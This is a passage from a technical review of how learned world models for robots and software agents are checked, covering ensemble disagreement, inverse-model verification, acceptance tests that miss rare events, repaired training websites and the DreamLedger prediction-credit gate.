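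The drift also inflated the predicted rewards. Over 5,000 rollouts per task and variant, purely imagined rollouts systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. The researchers suggest that a trained agent's common paths are mostly successful, so a rollout that drifts towards them picks up imagined rewards. The reward predictions were accurate when real observations corrected the latent state before each prediction.

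Some of the fall in disagreement would have happened without an attractor. If a researcher picks the ten highest readings out of many, the next readings will tend to be lower because part of each extreme was chance. This effect can't explain why the position error stayed high. The decoder adds some error, but with real observations it gave accurate positions from familiar starts, so it is unlikely to account for the growing gap. Selecting for high disagreement also excluded unfamiliar states on which the ensemble agreed from the beginning.

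World models that predict directly measured body states seem to behave differently. Berger and colleagues examined one from Infoprop on a simulated cheetah. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, correctly signalling the failure. Earlier studies of such models also found that disagreement tracked error. But the comparison in *Biased Dreams* is a single plot from a different version of the cheetah task, and the researchers describe their attractor plots as observations, not definitive findings.

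The results in *Biased Dreams* are hard to reconcile with the rising disagreement that Liu and colleagues found in a model of the same type. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues rewarded their policy for seeking disagreement, which would counteract any pull towards familiar states. Nobody has tested the AAAI filter on rollouts like those in *Biased Dreams*. But if disagreement returned to normal within three steps of a 16-step rollout, the filter would flag fewer than a quarter of the states and accept the rollout.

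Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these latent models learn. If so, a better uncertainty estimate wouldn't be enough. They leave other architectures to future work.

### Predictable and safe are different things

*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a driving study that Kwon, Delavari and Nam presented at ICML in 2026, reports a related failure. They trained a classifier to detect from a world model's internal state whether an obstacle was present. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.85 on states updated with real observations, but on imagined states it fell steadily from that level to 0.71 over 15 steps. The car avoided no obstacles unless the researchers supplied the obstacles' coordinates, in which case it avoided all 28.

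Ensemble disagreement gave no warning, scoring 0.52 at telling whether an obstacle was present. This is suggestive evidence from one training run. The classifier was trained on observed states, so part of its decline may reflect a change in how imagined states encode the obstacle rather than a loss of the information. A signal that fails to detect obstacles can also still rise when imagined states lose the obstacle, and checking for that would require a different test.

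Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, looked at what happens when a planner relies on disagreement to keep a robot safe. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre square containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with beams of light, had 32 beams. At each step the planner imagined 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest cost:

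*cost = distance to the goal at the end + λ × risk*

There was also a small penalty for effort. Wang kept the world model and planner fixed and changed only the definition of risk. The first version used the world model's disagreement. The second used the smallest distance to an obstacle along the imagined path, and the third used the time until the robot would come too close to an obstacle. The fourth used a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps to predict collisions. The table gives the percentage of 200 attempts that ended in a collision.

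| Definition of risk | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to obstacles | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement appeared to make the robot less safe. Wang's explanation is that the model predicts obstacles well once the lidar has detected them, and its uncertainty is highest in open areas with little data. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps that the model could predict.

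The rise from 26 to 34 per cent is 16 extra collisions in 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that difference could well be due to chance. The significance test that Wang reports compares the disagreement penalty with the learned predictor at *λ* = 5, where the difference is much larger. So there is good evidence that disagreement was a worse signal than the learned predictor, but weaker evidence that penalising it increased collisions.

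The planner's objective also had no collision penalty apart from the risk term, whereas MOPO subtracts uncertainty from a reward that already includes the damage. Wang's experiment therefore shows that uncertainty is a poor replacement for a collision penalty, but not how well it works alongside one. For the kitchen robot, the models may all agree that a hard push will spill the coffee. Subtracting uncertainty would then do little to discourage the push, so the −10 reward for a spill should rule it out.

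Wang instead bases the risk term on sensor readings and past collisions. The distance measure uses the last observed obstacle positions and assumes the obstacles stay still over the ten imagined steps. It still relies on the world model to predict the robot's own path, so an error in that prediction would carry over. The learned predictor needs no special sensor, but it does need a record of past collisions, and a robot near people shouldn't be collecting one. That record provides information from outside the world model, which any useful verifier needs.

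Wang recommends testing any signal against real outcomes on held-out data before using it as a penalty, and rejecting it if its AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement had an AUC of 0.60 here, so it would have failed this test. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in position can cause a crash. Uncertainty penalties work better where the robot observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

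### The cost of caution

Each of these methods also discards predictions that were right. In the coffee example, a penalty with *λ* = 5 made the robot go round the cup. If the real chance of a spill had been 2 per cent instead of 10, the push would have been worth 0.51 and the detour would have left the robot 0.31 worse off. The robot would still have taken the detour, because the five models would have given the same predictions and the penalty would have been the same.

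MOPO's one loss to unpenalised MBPO may be an example of this. On recordings of Hopper that mixed expert and mediocre play, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. MBPO's results varied widely between its six runs, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Copying the recorded actions scored 111.9, so neither method was a good choice on that dataset.

MOReL's theory gives a more exact account of the price. Kidambi and colleagues note that a combination of state and action can be unknown even if the model predicts it perfectly, because nobody can guarantee that it does. Their limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one includes the term:

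*2R_max/(1 − γ) × average of γᵀ*

*R_max* is the largest size of a reward, and *T* is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. With γ = 0.9, a best policy that does so at step 40 adds only about 1.5 per cent of the maximum. If it starts with an unfamiliar push, *T* is 0 and it adds the full maximum. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a robot's best option is one it has never tried, which is also when the robot has the most to gain from imagination.

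When an agent learns only from fixed recordings, nothing in training will correct an excessive penalty. The robot never pushes anything on a wet tray, so its models keep disagreeing about what would happen there. This is the hot stove effect, but here the penalty causes the avoidance even without a predicted spill. Choosing *λ* is difficult for the same reason, since only real trials can show whether the penalty is too strong.

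An agent that can still act can use disagreement among its models differently for different decisions. Disagreement can count against a push when the cup holds hot coffee and a person is at the table, but in favour of the same push when the cup is empty and the robot is choosing what to try next. Hansen and Wang's targeted data collection and Liu and colleagues' exploration reward both use disagreement in the second way. Neither would lead the robot to test the friction error, however, because all five models agree that the cup will tip.

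## Checks that do not depend on the world model

Five models that learned from the same recordings can all wrongly predict that a cup will tip. A check can expose this error only if it doesn't make the same one. Using separate software doesn't guarantee this, because two programs with no code in common can still learn from the same recordings or leave out the same detail.

Suppose each of two checks misses 10 per cent of a world model's errors. The number that get past both depends on how often the misses coincide. If *m* is the miss rate of each check and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

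*chance that both miss an error = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)*

If two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), 1 per cent of errors get past both. That share rises to 5.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, and to 10 per cent when both checks miss the same errors (*ρ* = 1), in which case the second check adds nothing.

Misses can also coincide because some errors are hard for any check to detect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 errors are easy, like a cup that vanishes, and 100 are hard, like a wrong friction value. Each check misses 2 per cent of the easy errors and 82 per cent of the hard ones, for a total of 100 misses, or 10 per cent. If the misses are independent within each group, both checks miss about 68 of the same errors, nearly all of them hard. A developer can measure the overlap by planting known errors and counting how many both checks miss, but only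 if the planted errors include hard ones.

People can also supply outside information. A developer might ask them which of two rollouts looks more realistic and retrain the world model on their preferences. They would object to a vanishing cup, but a cup that tips over because the model has the friction wrong looks natural. Dream2Fix's filters can also miss errors that look realistic.

A coding agent's tests can add little as a check, even though they run real code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that agents ran tests on 97 per cent of requests. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for all submissions. Passing runs came before 59 per cent of the failures, which implies that the remaining submissions failed roughly 9 per cent of the time. A pass was therefore almost no evidence that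 the agent had met the request. One likely reason is that an agent that misunderstands a request also misjudges which tests matter.

### Working backwards from the result

Ordinary video could help expose the friction error. Recordings that include a robot's actions are scarce, but videos of people moving cups are plentiful, and most of those cups slide. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses video without action labels to find where a world model is wrong.

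They split the check on a prediction into two parts. State plausibility asks whether the predicted state could follow from the current one at all. Action reachability asks whether this particular action could have led there. The split comes from Bayes' rule:

*p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s) × p(a | s, s′) / p(a | s)*

The first factor on the right doesn't involve the action, so a model can learn it from ordinary video. The second calls for an inverse model, which compares the states before and after and infers the action between them. World Action Verifier (WAV) combines the two as follows:

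1. A generator trained on video proposes several plausible future states, such as the cup standing ten centimetres further left.
2. The inverse model infers an action that could lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action.
4. The agent carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state, and the real outcome joins the training data.

In the kitchen, the generator might propose a cup that has slid, and the inverse model might infer a gentle push. The world model would then predict that the push causes a spill. That mismatch would lead the robot to try a real push, which it would never do based on ensemble disagreement. The mismatch doesn't show which of the three models is wrong, so the robot needs the result of the real push to find out. WAV chooses experiments but doesn't approve or block the robot's ordinary actions.

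The order of the steps matters because the world model is often the least reliable of the three when labelled data are scarce. If the check instead started with an action, used the world model to predict its result and then tested whether the inverse model recovered the action, the inverse model might receive a state unlike anything in its training data.

Inferring an action can be easier than predicting a whole scene because much of the scene is irrelevant. To work out how the gripper moved, the robot can ignore the curtains, the kettle and the person at the sink. WAV's inverse model therefore learns a mask that keeps only a small part of each state. For a simplified linear system with random noise, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the advantage:

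*forward error / inverse error ≥ [ (d_s + d_a)/(2d_z) × d_s/d_a ] × [ σ_s/(λσ_a) ]² × (n − 2d_z − 1)/(n − d_s − d_a − 1)*

Both errors are expected squared errors, converted into the same units. The state has *d_s* dimensions, the action has *d_a*, and the part of the state that the inverse model uses has *d_z*. There are *n* labelled examples. The noise in the scene is *σ_s*, and the ambiguity that remains when inferring an action from its result is *σ_a*. *λ* is the most an error in the action can grow when it affects the state.

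For a scene of 100 numbers, an action of 5 and a mask that keeps 10, the first factor is 105. The last factor falls from about 1.9 with 200 labelled examples to about 1.01 with 10,000, so the inverse model's advantage is greatest when data are scarce. The middle factor can cancel this advantage. For example, if dried jam holds a cup in place, a light push and a firm push leave it in the same position, so no inverse model can distinguish them from the cup alone.

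In a grid world, the researchers trained both kinds of model on scenes with six objects and tested them on scenes with up to 14. The world model's accuracy fell quickly as the number of objects rose, while the inverse model's held steady. The comparison favored the inverse model, because it received the true next state and a simulator carried out the action it inferred. Within WAV, the inverse model has to use a state that the generator produced.

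The researchers then compared ways of choosing which new data to collect, in rounds of 100 steps. WAV and an oracle that knew the world model's true errors both led to lower prediction errors than choosing by uncertainty or at random. The published comparison comes from the second of three rounds, where the differences were clearest. Across nine simulated tasks, the researchers report that WAV was about twice as data-efficient as existing methods and that policies trained with the resulting world models improved by about 22 per cent.

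WAV's inverse model still learns from the same action-labelled recordings as the world model. If every gentle push in those recordings is on a full cup and every hard push is on an empty one, the inverse model can infer how hard the push was from how full the cup is, and ignore what happened to the cup.

If the generator's videos contain few spills, it will seldom propose one. When the world model wrongly predicts that a push is safe, the proposed slide will then match the predicted slide, and WAV will not select that push for testing. In this kitchen, WAV would probably find false predictions of a spill more easily than false predictions of safety.

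### Testing a suspected cause

Software agents can often run experiments that a robot can't, because a program's files can be copied and restored. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefWeaver, a system that uses this ability to test proposed causes of failure when an agent gets stuck on a long task in a computer terminal.

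Take the faulty database query from earlier, which should find people who are at least 18 but asks for ages above 18. BeliefWeaver would handle it roughly like this:

1. A language model proposes a cause ("the query leaves out people who are exactly 18"), along with the evidence to collect and the test that a repair should pass.
2. The system writes a diagnostic command and runs it in a temporary copy of the environment. Here, the command might add an 18-year-old to the copy and run the query.
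3. A language model compares the output with what the proposed cause predicts, and returns one of three verdicts: consistent, insufficient or contradicted.
4. The agent may act on the cause only if the verdict is "consistent" and the target test doesn't already pass.
5. After the attempted repair, the benchmark's own verifier scores the result. The system keeps an improvement and rolls back anything else, but it remembers what it learned from both.

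This probe produces a new observation, whereas Hybrid-WM's gate compares one prediction with another. If the 18-year-old appears in the results, that is evidence against the proposed cause, however convincing it sounded.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 113 tasks from three benchmarks, using the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each row of the table adds something to the row above. The score is the share of tests passed or the graded reward, averaged over tasks.

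| Set-up | Final score |
|---|---|
| Agent continues on its own | 48.6% |
| With checkpoints and rollback | 51.5% |
| With diagnostic probes and target checks | 49.8% |
| With lasting beliefs about causes and the evidence gate | 53.7% |

The full system scored 5.1 points higher than the agent on its own, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. Adding checkpoints and rollback produced more than half of that gain. Adding the probes then lowered the score slightly, and it rose again only after the system gained a lasting record of evidence and a gate that used the verdicts to decide what the agent could try. Those two features were added together, so the experiment can't show how much the gate contributed. The full system also made about 33 controller calls per task, compared with about 9 for the version without the gate.

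The computer determines only what the commands return, so much still depends on a language model's judgement. The model proposes the causes, writes the commands and interprets the output, and a single misunderstanding could affect all three steps.

A verdict of "consistent" is also weak evidence, because several causes may produce the same output. An 18-year-old could be missing from the results because the query has the wrong threshold or because it reads from an old copy of the table. A better probe would also add a 19-year-old. If only the 18-year-old is missing, the threshold is the more likely cause, and if both are missing, the old copy is more likely.

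In a further test, a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to write the probes, judge the evidence and do two related jobs. The final score rose to 58.4 per cent. This suggests that judging doesn't need a very large model, but task scores don't measure how often the verdicts were right.

Wu and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a verifier and a reliable way to restore earlier states, and a robot handling a cup of coffee has neither. It can't tip the cup on a temporary copy of the table and then return to the original, so the closest equivalent would be to test the action in a conventional physics simulator or with a spare cup of water.

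### The chance of missing a rare event

Some world models are programs. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* describes using a language model to translate a game's rules and records of play into Python code that computes the next state, lists the legal moves and detects the end of the game. A planning algorithm then uses the code to search for good moves.

A natural acceptance test is to run the program alongside the real environment and reject it if any prediction is wrong. This check uses real outcomes, so it has the independence that rollouts lack. Its weakness is that it can only catch errors in situations that arise during the test. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, works out how often it will miss one. If an event has probability *r* of occurring in each test rollout, and the *N* rollouts are independent, then:

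*chance that the test never encounters the event = (1 − r)ᴺ*

If an event occurs in 1 per cent of rollouts (*r* = 0.01), as with the snapped cup handle, the chance of never seeing it is 37 per cent with 100 rollouts and 4.9 per cent with 300. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent takes about 3/*r* rollouts, or about 3,000 for an event that occurs once in a thousand.

The value of *r* depends on how the actions are chosen. In a kitchen program that leaves out the edge of the table, random pushes would seldom move a cup that far, but a planner looking for somewhere to put the cup might choose the empty space beyond the edge every time.

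Aguilar Martín built a simulated version of this problem. A cart moves along a track with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large reward. The faulty model is exact except that it has no wall. The table shows what happens when the acceptance test consists of 40 attempts with random actions.

| Wall position | Random attempts that hit the wall | Chance that all 40 miss it | Planner's return with the faulty model |
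|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | about 0 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | about 0 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

The same planner went left and earned 17.77 with the correct model. With the faulty one, it drove into the wall in all 20 attempts at every position. It stayed there because at each step the model predicted that the cart was about to pass through. Random actions averaged 0.53, mostly from a few lucky attempts.

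The faulty model was more likely to pass when collisions were rarer in testing, but the planner's chance of collision stayed at 100 per cent. This is an unusually pure case of model exploitation, because the model had only one error and the planner exploited it every time.

Stricter tolerances don't help. The test normally allowed differences of up to 0.01, and Aguilar Martín tried values from a billionth to 0.3 with little effect on how often the test caught the missing wall. The faulty prediction is wrong by about 4.2 at the wall, so the test would catch the error with any of these tolerances if it reached the wall.

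A second faulty model included the wall but doubled the cart's drag. The test rejected this model every time, although the planner performed exactly as well with it as with the correct model. With the wall at position 8, the same test accepted the model without the wall in about two-thirds of 300 trials. The number of visible errors was therefore a poor predictor of the harm they would do.

### Programs written by a language model

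The same thing happened when language models wrote the programs. GPT-5.4 and a smaller version received 40 recorded attempts and a description of the cart that omitted the wall. The same 40 attempts then served as the acceptance test.

With the wall at position 8, half of the sets of recordings contained no collision. Every program written from one of those sets passed the test but left the planner stuck at the wall. When the recordings included a collision, both language models inferred the rule and wrote it into the program correctly.

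They did much worse when the obstacle was a region of a plane, such as a circular patch that stops anything entering it. None of 156 programs written from recordings that included such contacts recovered the right rule. Most often, the program replaced the region with a threshold on one coordinate. So recording the rare event is necessary, but the program's author also has to infer the right rule from it.

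Testing a program on the recordings used to write it looks like an obvious mistake, and a separate set of recordings does remove one kind of self-confirmation. It catches programs that fit their own examples by accident. But it does less for rare events than the word "independent" suggests. If a program leaves out the wall whenever its training recordings do, and fails the test whenever the test recordings include a collision, then:

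*chance that the recordings lack the wall and the program still passes = (1 − r)^(N_training + N_test)*

The chance of this failure depends only on the total number of attempts. For *r* = 0.01, writing the program from 150 attempts and testing it on the same 150 gives a 22 per cent chance of this failure. Testing it on another 150 cuts the chance to 4.9 per cent, but so does using all 300 attempts for both writing and testing. The improvement on rare events comes from the extra attempts, and random attempts rarely reach the wall in either set.

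A better approach is to test the routes the planner prefers. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a companion paper about games, compares the acceptance test to methods for estimating the chance of rare events, which sample more often near the event. A single real run of the planner's preferred route would have driven the cart into the wall. If a person were in the robot's way, the developer would want to make that run in a simulator or with a dummy.

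The planner used for such a test has to be at least as capable as the one that will use the model. *An Enclosed Mode Is a Gauge Choice* (2026) reports that a faulty model appeared harmless because the planner's list of candidate actions didn't include driving straight along an axis. Adding those actions let the planner exploit the model. A developer who upgrades the planner should therefore repeat the test, even if the world model hasn't changed.

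Aguilar Martín also tried limiting the damage after a wrong prediction. When the cart hits the wall, the planner marks that position and cuts short any later imagined route that crosses it. In the cart task and a similar pendulum task, one collision was enough to stop the exploitation. The method worked less well with a circular obstacle, where the planner has to mark a whole boundary, and at the hardest setting it failed in 7 of 20 attempts. Because the first collision still has to happen, the method is better suited to tasks where a collision does little harm.

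### Repairing generated websites

A world model used for training can also be wrong by setting tasks that nobody could complete. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 websites, including shops, banks and health services, that a language model had generated as practice for web agents. The average site had 12.4 defects, and only 48.6 per cent of tasks were possible.

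One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse was listed at $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on the product page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but left the cart empty, and no button could place the order. An agent that did everything right would still have failed, and reinforcement learning would have treated its correct actions as mistakes.

The repair process converts each site into pages, links, database records and rules for when a task is complete. Ordinary code looks for broken links and invalid data, and language models look for contradictions and missing steps. The system repairs the most serious defects first and checks again. It stops when it has found at least one sequence of actions that completes each task.

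During training, fixed rules determine what most clicks do. A language model proposes a change only when an action would alter the stored data, such as placing an order. The program accepts the change only if it affects permitted fields and keeps the database consistent. With this validation, 2.8 per cent of such changes broke the site's rules, compared with 10.7 per cent without it.

After repair, 94.8 per cent of tasks were possible and the average number of defects was 3.3. Zhang and colleagues then trained small policies on the sites and tested them on three outside benchmarks, with no further training. The table gives the policies' success rates.

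| Training sites | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repair seems to have helped on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On the 180 WebArena tasks, the first two rows differ by only about four tasks, which could be chance. The rest of the improvement came from rewarding partial progress, which the system measures from the database. A language model that judged progress from the visible page gave too much credit when the page looked right but the stored data were wrong.

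The search that produced the 94.8 per cent figure also guided the repairs, so it could not independently confirm their success. The researchers therefore audited 720 tasks with a second program, which used separate code to list the possible actions and searched them in a different order. It found that 92.9 per cent of the tasks could be completed. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and completed 91.7 per cent.

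These results make it unlikely that a fault in the first search explains the improvement. But a second search can't detect a wrong completion rule if both programs use the same rule. For example, if the rule for the mouse task accepted an order for a keyboard, both searches could classify the task as possible. A person replaying the task might notice the error, although here the researchers replayed the tasks themselves.

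The simplest method in the comparison used code that checked only links, data formats and similar rules. It raised the share of tasks that the automatic measure rated possible from 48.6 to 53.2 per cent, but the success rate of people attempting the tasks fell from 36.9 to 27.2 per cent. Such an audit is worth doing because a developer who looked only at the automatic measure would have concluded that the sites had improved.

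## Gates based on real outcomes

An acceptance test checks a world model before a robot relies on it, but the robot may later encounter cups and tables that the test didn't cover. A gate based on real outcomes keeps testing the model while the robot works. Weather forecasters have for decades kept records comparing their forecasts with the weather that followed, and used them to work out how accurate they were in different conditions. DreamLedger, the prediction log that Li and colleagues built for robots, keeps the same kind of record for a world model and uses it to decide which new predictions a robot may rely on.

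### From prediction to record

Suppose the kitchen robot's world model predicts that a push will slide a full cup ten centimetres to the left and leave it upright. DreamLedger would handle the prediction like this:

1. Before the push, the program freezes the prediction together with the test that will decide whether it was right, such as "upright and within 4 centimetres of the predicted spot".
2. The robot pushes the cup.
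3. When the wrist camera sees the cup again, the program settles the prediction by applying the test.
4. It discards the outcome if it can't separate an error in the model from an error in the robot's sensing.
5. Otherwise it adds the result to the record for that cell, which is a combination of condition (full cups), region (the left half of the table) and horizon (one push ahead).
6. Before the next such push, it uses the record to estimate the chance that the new prediction is right. This estimate is the prediction's credit. If it falls below a threshold, the robot has to take another look or plan fewer steps ahead.

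The test has to match what the planner uses. If the plan only requires the cup to be out of the way, the program should check the cup's predicted final position against the real one and ignore its path. The tolerance also has to allow for random variation. In simulated pushing, contact between gripper and object made the result vary by about 3.4 centimetres, so a tolerance of 2.5 centimetres would fail even an accurate model about half the time. A loose tolerance hides errors. On a real robot arm, almost no predictions failed in the warm-up trials at 9 centimetres, but 45 of 256 failed when the researchers rechecked the same records at 4 centimetres.

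Discarding doubtful outcomes keeps a badly placed camera from ruining the model's record, but it can bias that record if failures are harder to see than successes. Suppose the robot makes 100 pushes, of which 80 go as predicted, and half of the 20 failures send the cup out of the camera's view. The program then settles only 90 pushes and records the model as right 89 per cent of the time instead of 80. Li and colleagues report how many outcomes they leave out, which shows how large this bias could be. In one set of trials with the real arm, the robot used 1,062 predictions. The program settled 949, discarded 108 and had five still pending when the attempts ended.

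In the simplest version, credit is the fraction of a cell's settled predictions that were correct. If the cell has fewer than 25 settled predictions, the program widens it, for example by combining both halves of the table. Most of the simulated tests used a fuller version, in which a small statistical model combines this history with current signals such as the world model's own confidence estimate.

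### When to look first

The threshold can come from a comparison of two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the prediction is right, *C_look* the cost of another look and *C_burn* the cost of relying on a prediction that turns out wrong, which Li and colleagues call a burn. Relying on the prediction has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_burn*, so it is cheaper than looking when:

*(1 − p) × C_burn < C_look*

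Rearranging gives:

*p > 1 − C_look / C_burn*

If looking has a penalty of 1 and a burn has a penalty of 5, the robot should rely on the prediction only when *p* is above 0.8. Relying on it has an expected penalty of 0.5 at *p* = 0.9 and 1.5 at *p* = 0.7, compared with 1 for looking.

This assumes that looking always prevents a burn. If it prevents only half of the burns, looking is less useful, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/(0.5 × 5), or 0.6. A poor camera angle is therefore a reason to look less often, even though it feels like a reason for more caution. In several of the simulated tests, the researchers instead used warm-up trials to set the threshold so that no more than 20 per cent of the allowed predictions would fail.

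### Gates that refuse equally often

In simulated drone flights with a weak world model, DreamLedger cut the number of failed predictions the drone relied on from 50.3 to 19.3 per 20 flights. The drone reached its goal in 68.3 per cent of flights with or without DreamLedger, but never when it couldn't use predictions. The drop in failed predictions overstates the gate's benefit, though, because any gate that refuses predictions leaves fewer that can fail.

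Li and colleagues therefore compared gates that refused equally often and counted failures per used prediction. The table shows results from ten random seeds of a two-dimensional navigation task. Each row gives the difference from DreamLedger, so a positive number in the first column means more failures.

| Gate | Failures per 100 used predictions | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Current signals without history | +2.2 | +8 points |
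| History erased after each attempt | +2.7 | +7 points |
| History frozen after warm-up | 0.0 | +0.7 points |
| Simple counts in each cell | −0.3 | −3 points |
| Random refusal | +0.3 | −6 points |

In a smaller test of the same world model, the full method had about 7.5 failures per 100 used predictions. History helped the method refuse predictions that were more likely to fail. But the robot reached the goal more often with the two gates that had no lasting history, because a wrong prediction didn't always stop it from getting there. Random refusal had only a slightly higher failure rate, and that difference can't be distinguished from noise when the analysis treats each seed as one observation.

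The clearest evidence that DreamLedger outperforms random refusal comes from a simulated arm that pushes objects. The first ten seeds were inconclusive, so the researchers settled their analysis before running ten more. In these, DreamLedger had 4.8 fewer failures per 100 predictions used than random refusal (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 8.7). It also needed 0.28 fewer probes (touches or changes of viewpoint) per attempt. Its success rate was 2.9 points higher, but the interval includes zero (−0.8 to 6.7). Pooling all 20 seeds gives a success-rate gain of 3.8 points (1.0 to 6.7).

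Erasing the history after each attempt did more damage in the pushing task than in navigation. In the first ten seeds, it cut success from 90 to 73 per cent because the arm rarely built up enough credit to rely on a prediction. The gate that used only current signals reached 93 per cent, but it probed once per attempt, compared with 0.55 times for DreamLedger. The researchers estimate that this gate becomes the better choice if one unfinished pushing task is considered worse than about 14 burns.

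The simple counts did nearly as well as the full method when records were long, and the history added little when they were short. In two sets of drone flights, DreamLedger was not consistently better than ensemble disagreement at ranking predictions by how likely they were to fail.

The navigation table also shows no benefit from settling new predictions after warm-up, as expected in a world that doesn't change. In another test, the researchers added 15 per cent more obstacles to one area after warm-up. A gate that kept updating its record then relied on 2.3 fewer failed predictions per attempt than one with a frozen record (0.8 to 4.0).

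### The real arm

Li and colleagues next ran 63 attempts on a Franka robot arm, which had to push objects into a goal area within 14 actions. They calculated the threshold, 0.816, from estimates of 4.0 seconds for a look and 21.7 seconds for a burn. One gate used DreamLedger and another allowed every prediction. A third refused predictions at random 48 per cent of the time, but only for the irregular and slippery objects.

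| Gate | Tasks completed | Burns per attempt | Probes per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamLedger | 18 of 21 | 1.19 | 3.24 | 163 seconds |
| Allow everything | 20 of 21 | 1.19 | 0 | 117 seconds |
| Random refusal | 21 of 21 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 105 seconds |

These results don't favour DreamLedger, but the samples are small and a faulty probe explains part of the gap. At first, the probe moved only 1.5 centimetres into the space where the object should be, and sometimes stopped short of it. In two attempts, the robot used all 14 actions on probes. After the researchers lengthened the probe to 5 centimetres, DreamLedger completed 11 of 11 tasks, compared with 11 of 12 with no gate and 12 of 12 with random refusal. Its burns fell to 0.73 per attempt, but counting failed predictions about the probes brought the total to 1.64, slightly above the 1.58 with no gate.

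The longer probes also took much more time than was assumed in setting the threshold. They averaged 27.4 seconds, compared with 26.7 for an ordinary push. If a burn wastes roughly as much time as one push, the threshold formula gives a value below zero, so on time alone the robot should never probe. A burn that spills something does harm beyond the lost time, and the formula has to include that harm.

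One attempt shows that the gate can work as designed but respond slowly. During warm-up, the model made 52 predictions about cylinders, all correct. It then got one more right and the next 12 wrong, which lowered its credit to 53/65, or 0.8154. This was just below the threshold, so the gate blocked the next push. By then the robot had only one action left. It used that action on a probe, but the prediction for the probe was also wrong, and the task was left unfinished.

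A long record of correct predictions makes this delay worse. With a threshold of 0.8, a model with 100 correct predictions has to fail 26 times in a row before the gate blocks it. A designer could count only the last 50 predictions, which would cut the number to 11, but rare failures would then drop out of the record sooner.

### Predictions the gate refuses

When the gate rejects a prediction, the robot normally doesn't take the action that would test it. The cell may then get no new outcomes while its credit is low, so the gate can create the same avoidance loop as a false alarm.

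Observation can break the loop when the thing predicted already exists. If the model predicts that a passage is clear and the gate refuses the prediction, the robot can move to a better viewpoint and check. In the navigation task, observation settled 64 per cent of refused predictions within the same attempt. Of the refused predictions the robot observed, 32.6 per cent were wrong, compared with 20.8 per cent of the allowed ones. But when one area became much harder to predict, the gate refused more predictions than the robot could check, and only 4 to 5 per cent were settled.

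A robot can't test a prediction about an action just by looking. A camera can show where the cup is, but not where it would go if the robot pushed it. On the Franka arm, a probe therefore tested only the prediction about the probe itself, not the one about the refused push.

A randomised audit checks whether such predictions are right by carrying out a random share of the actions the gate would have refused. Li and colleagues ran such an audit in simulated navigation over ten seeds. The table gives the results when one in five refusals was audited.

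| Conditions | Threshold | Refused predictions that were wrong | Allowed predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6 | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| Normal | 0.7 | 34.1% | 18.8% |
| One area degraded | 0.6 | 71.9% | 20.3% |
| One area degraded | 0.7 | 52.7% | 19.4% |

The predictions the gate refused were right less often than those it allowed, and the difference was largest where part of the world had become hard to predict. With a threshold of 0.6, the gate refuses predictions it gives less than a 60 per cent chance of being right, yet in the first row about 69 per cent of the audited predictions it refused were right. The gate's estimates for these predictions were too low on average, which only the audit revealed.

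Audits also give an estimate of how often the model is wrong across all the predictions that reach the gate. If the robot audits one refusal in five, each audited result stands for five. Suppose it allows 800 predictions, of which 160 fail, and audits 40 of 200 refusals, of which 12 fail. The overall failure rate is then:

*(160 + 5 × 12) / (800 + 5 × 40) = 220 / 1,000 = 22%*

An estimate based only on the allowed predictions would have been 20 per cent. In the degraded worlds, the researchers' corrected estimate was about 12 percentage points higher than the rate among allowed predictions.

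These audits would not find the kitchen robot's friction error, because that error makes the model predict a spill and the audits never test predicted failures. In navigation, DreamLedger keeps the robot's existing rule of avoiding any square the model predicts is occupied. Its gate considers only squares predicted to be free, and the audits sample only what the gate refused. A designer would also have to audit predicted failures, using a spare cup of water instead of someone's coffee. If the robot has a reason to push the cup twice a day and audits 5 per cent of the pushes it would otherwise avoid, 40 audited pushes will take about 400 days.

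### Comparable cases

An untried push gets its credit from pushes the robot has made. This works only if the tried and untried cases in a cell are equally likely to go wrong, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose a cell covers all full cups on the wooden table. If the robot has pushed only wide mugs, which rarely tip, its record is weak evidence about a tall glass in the same cell.

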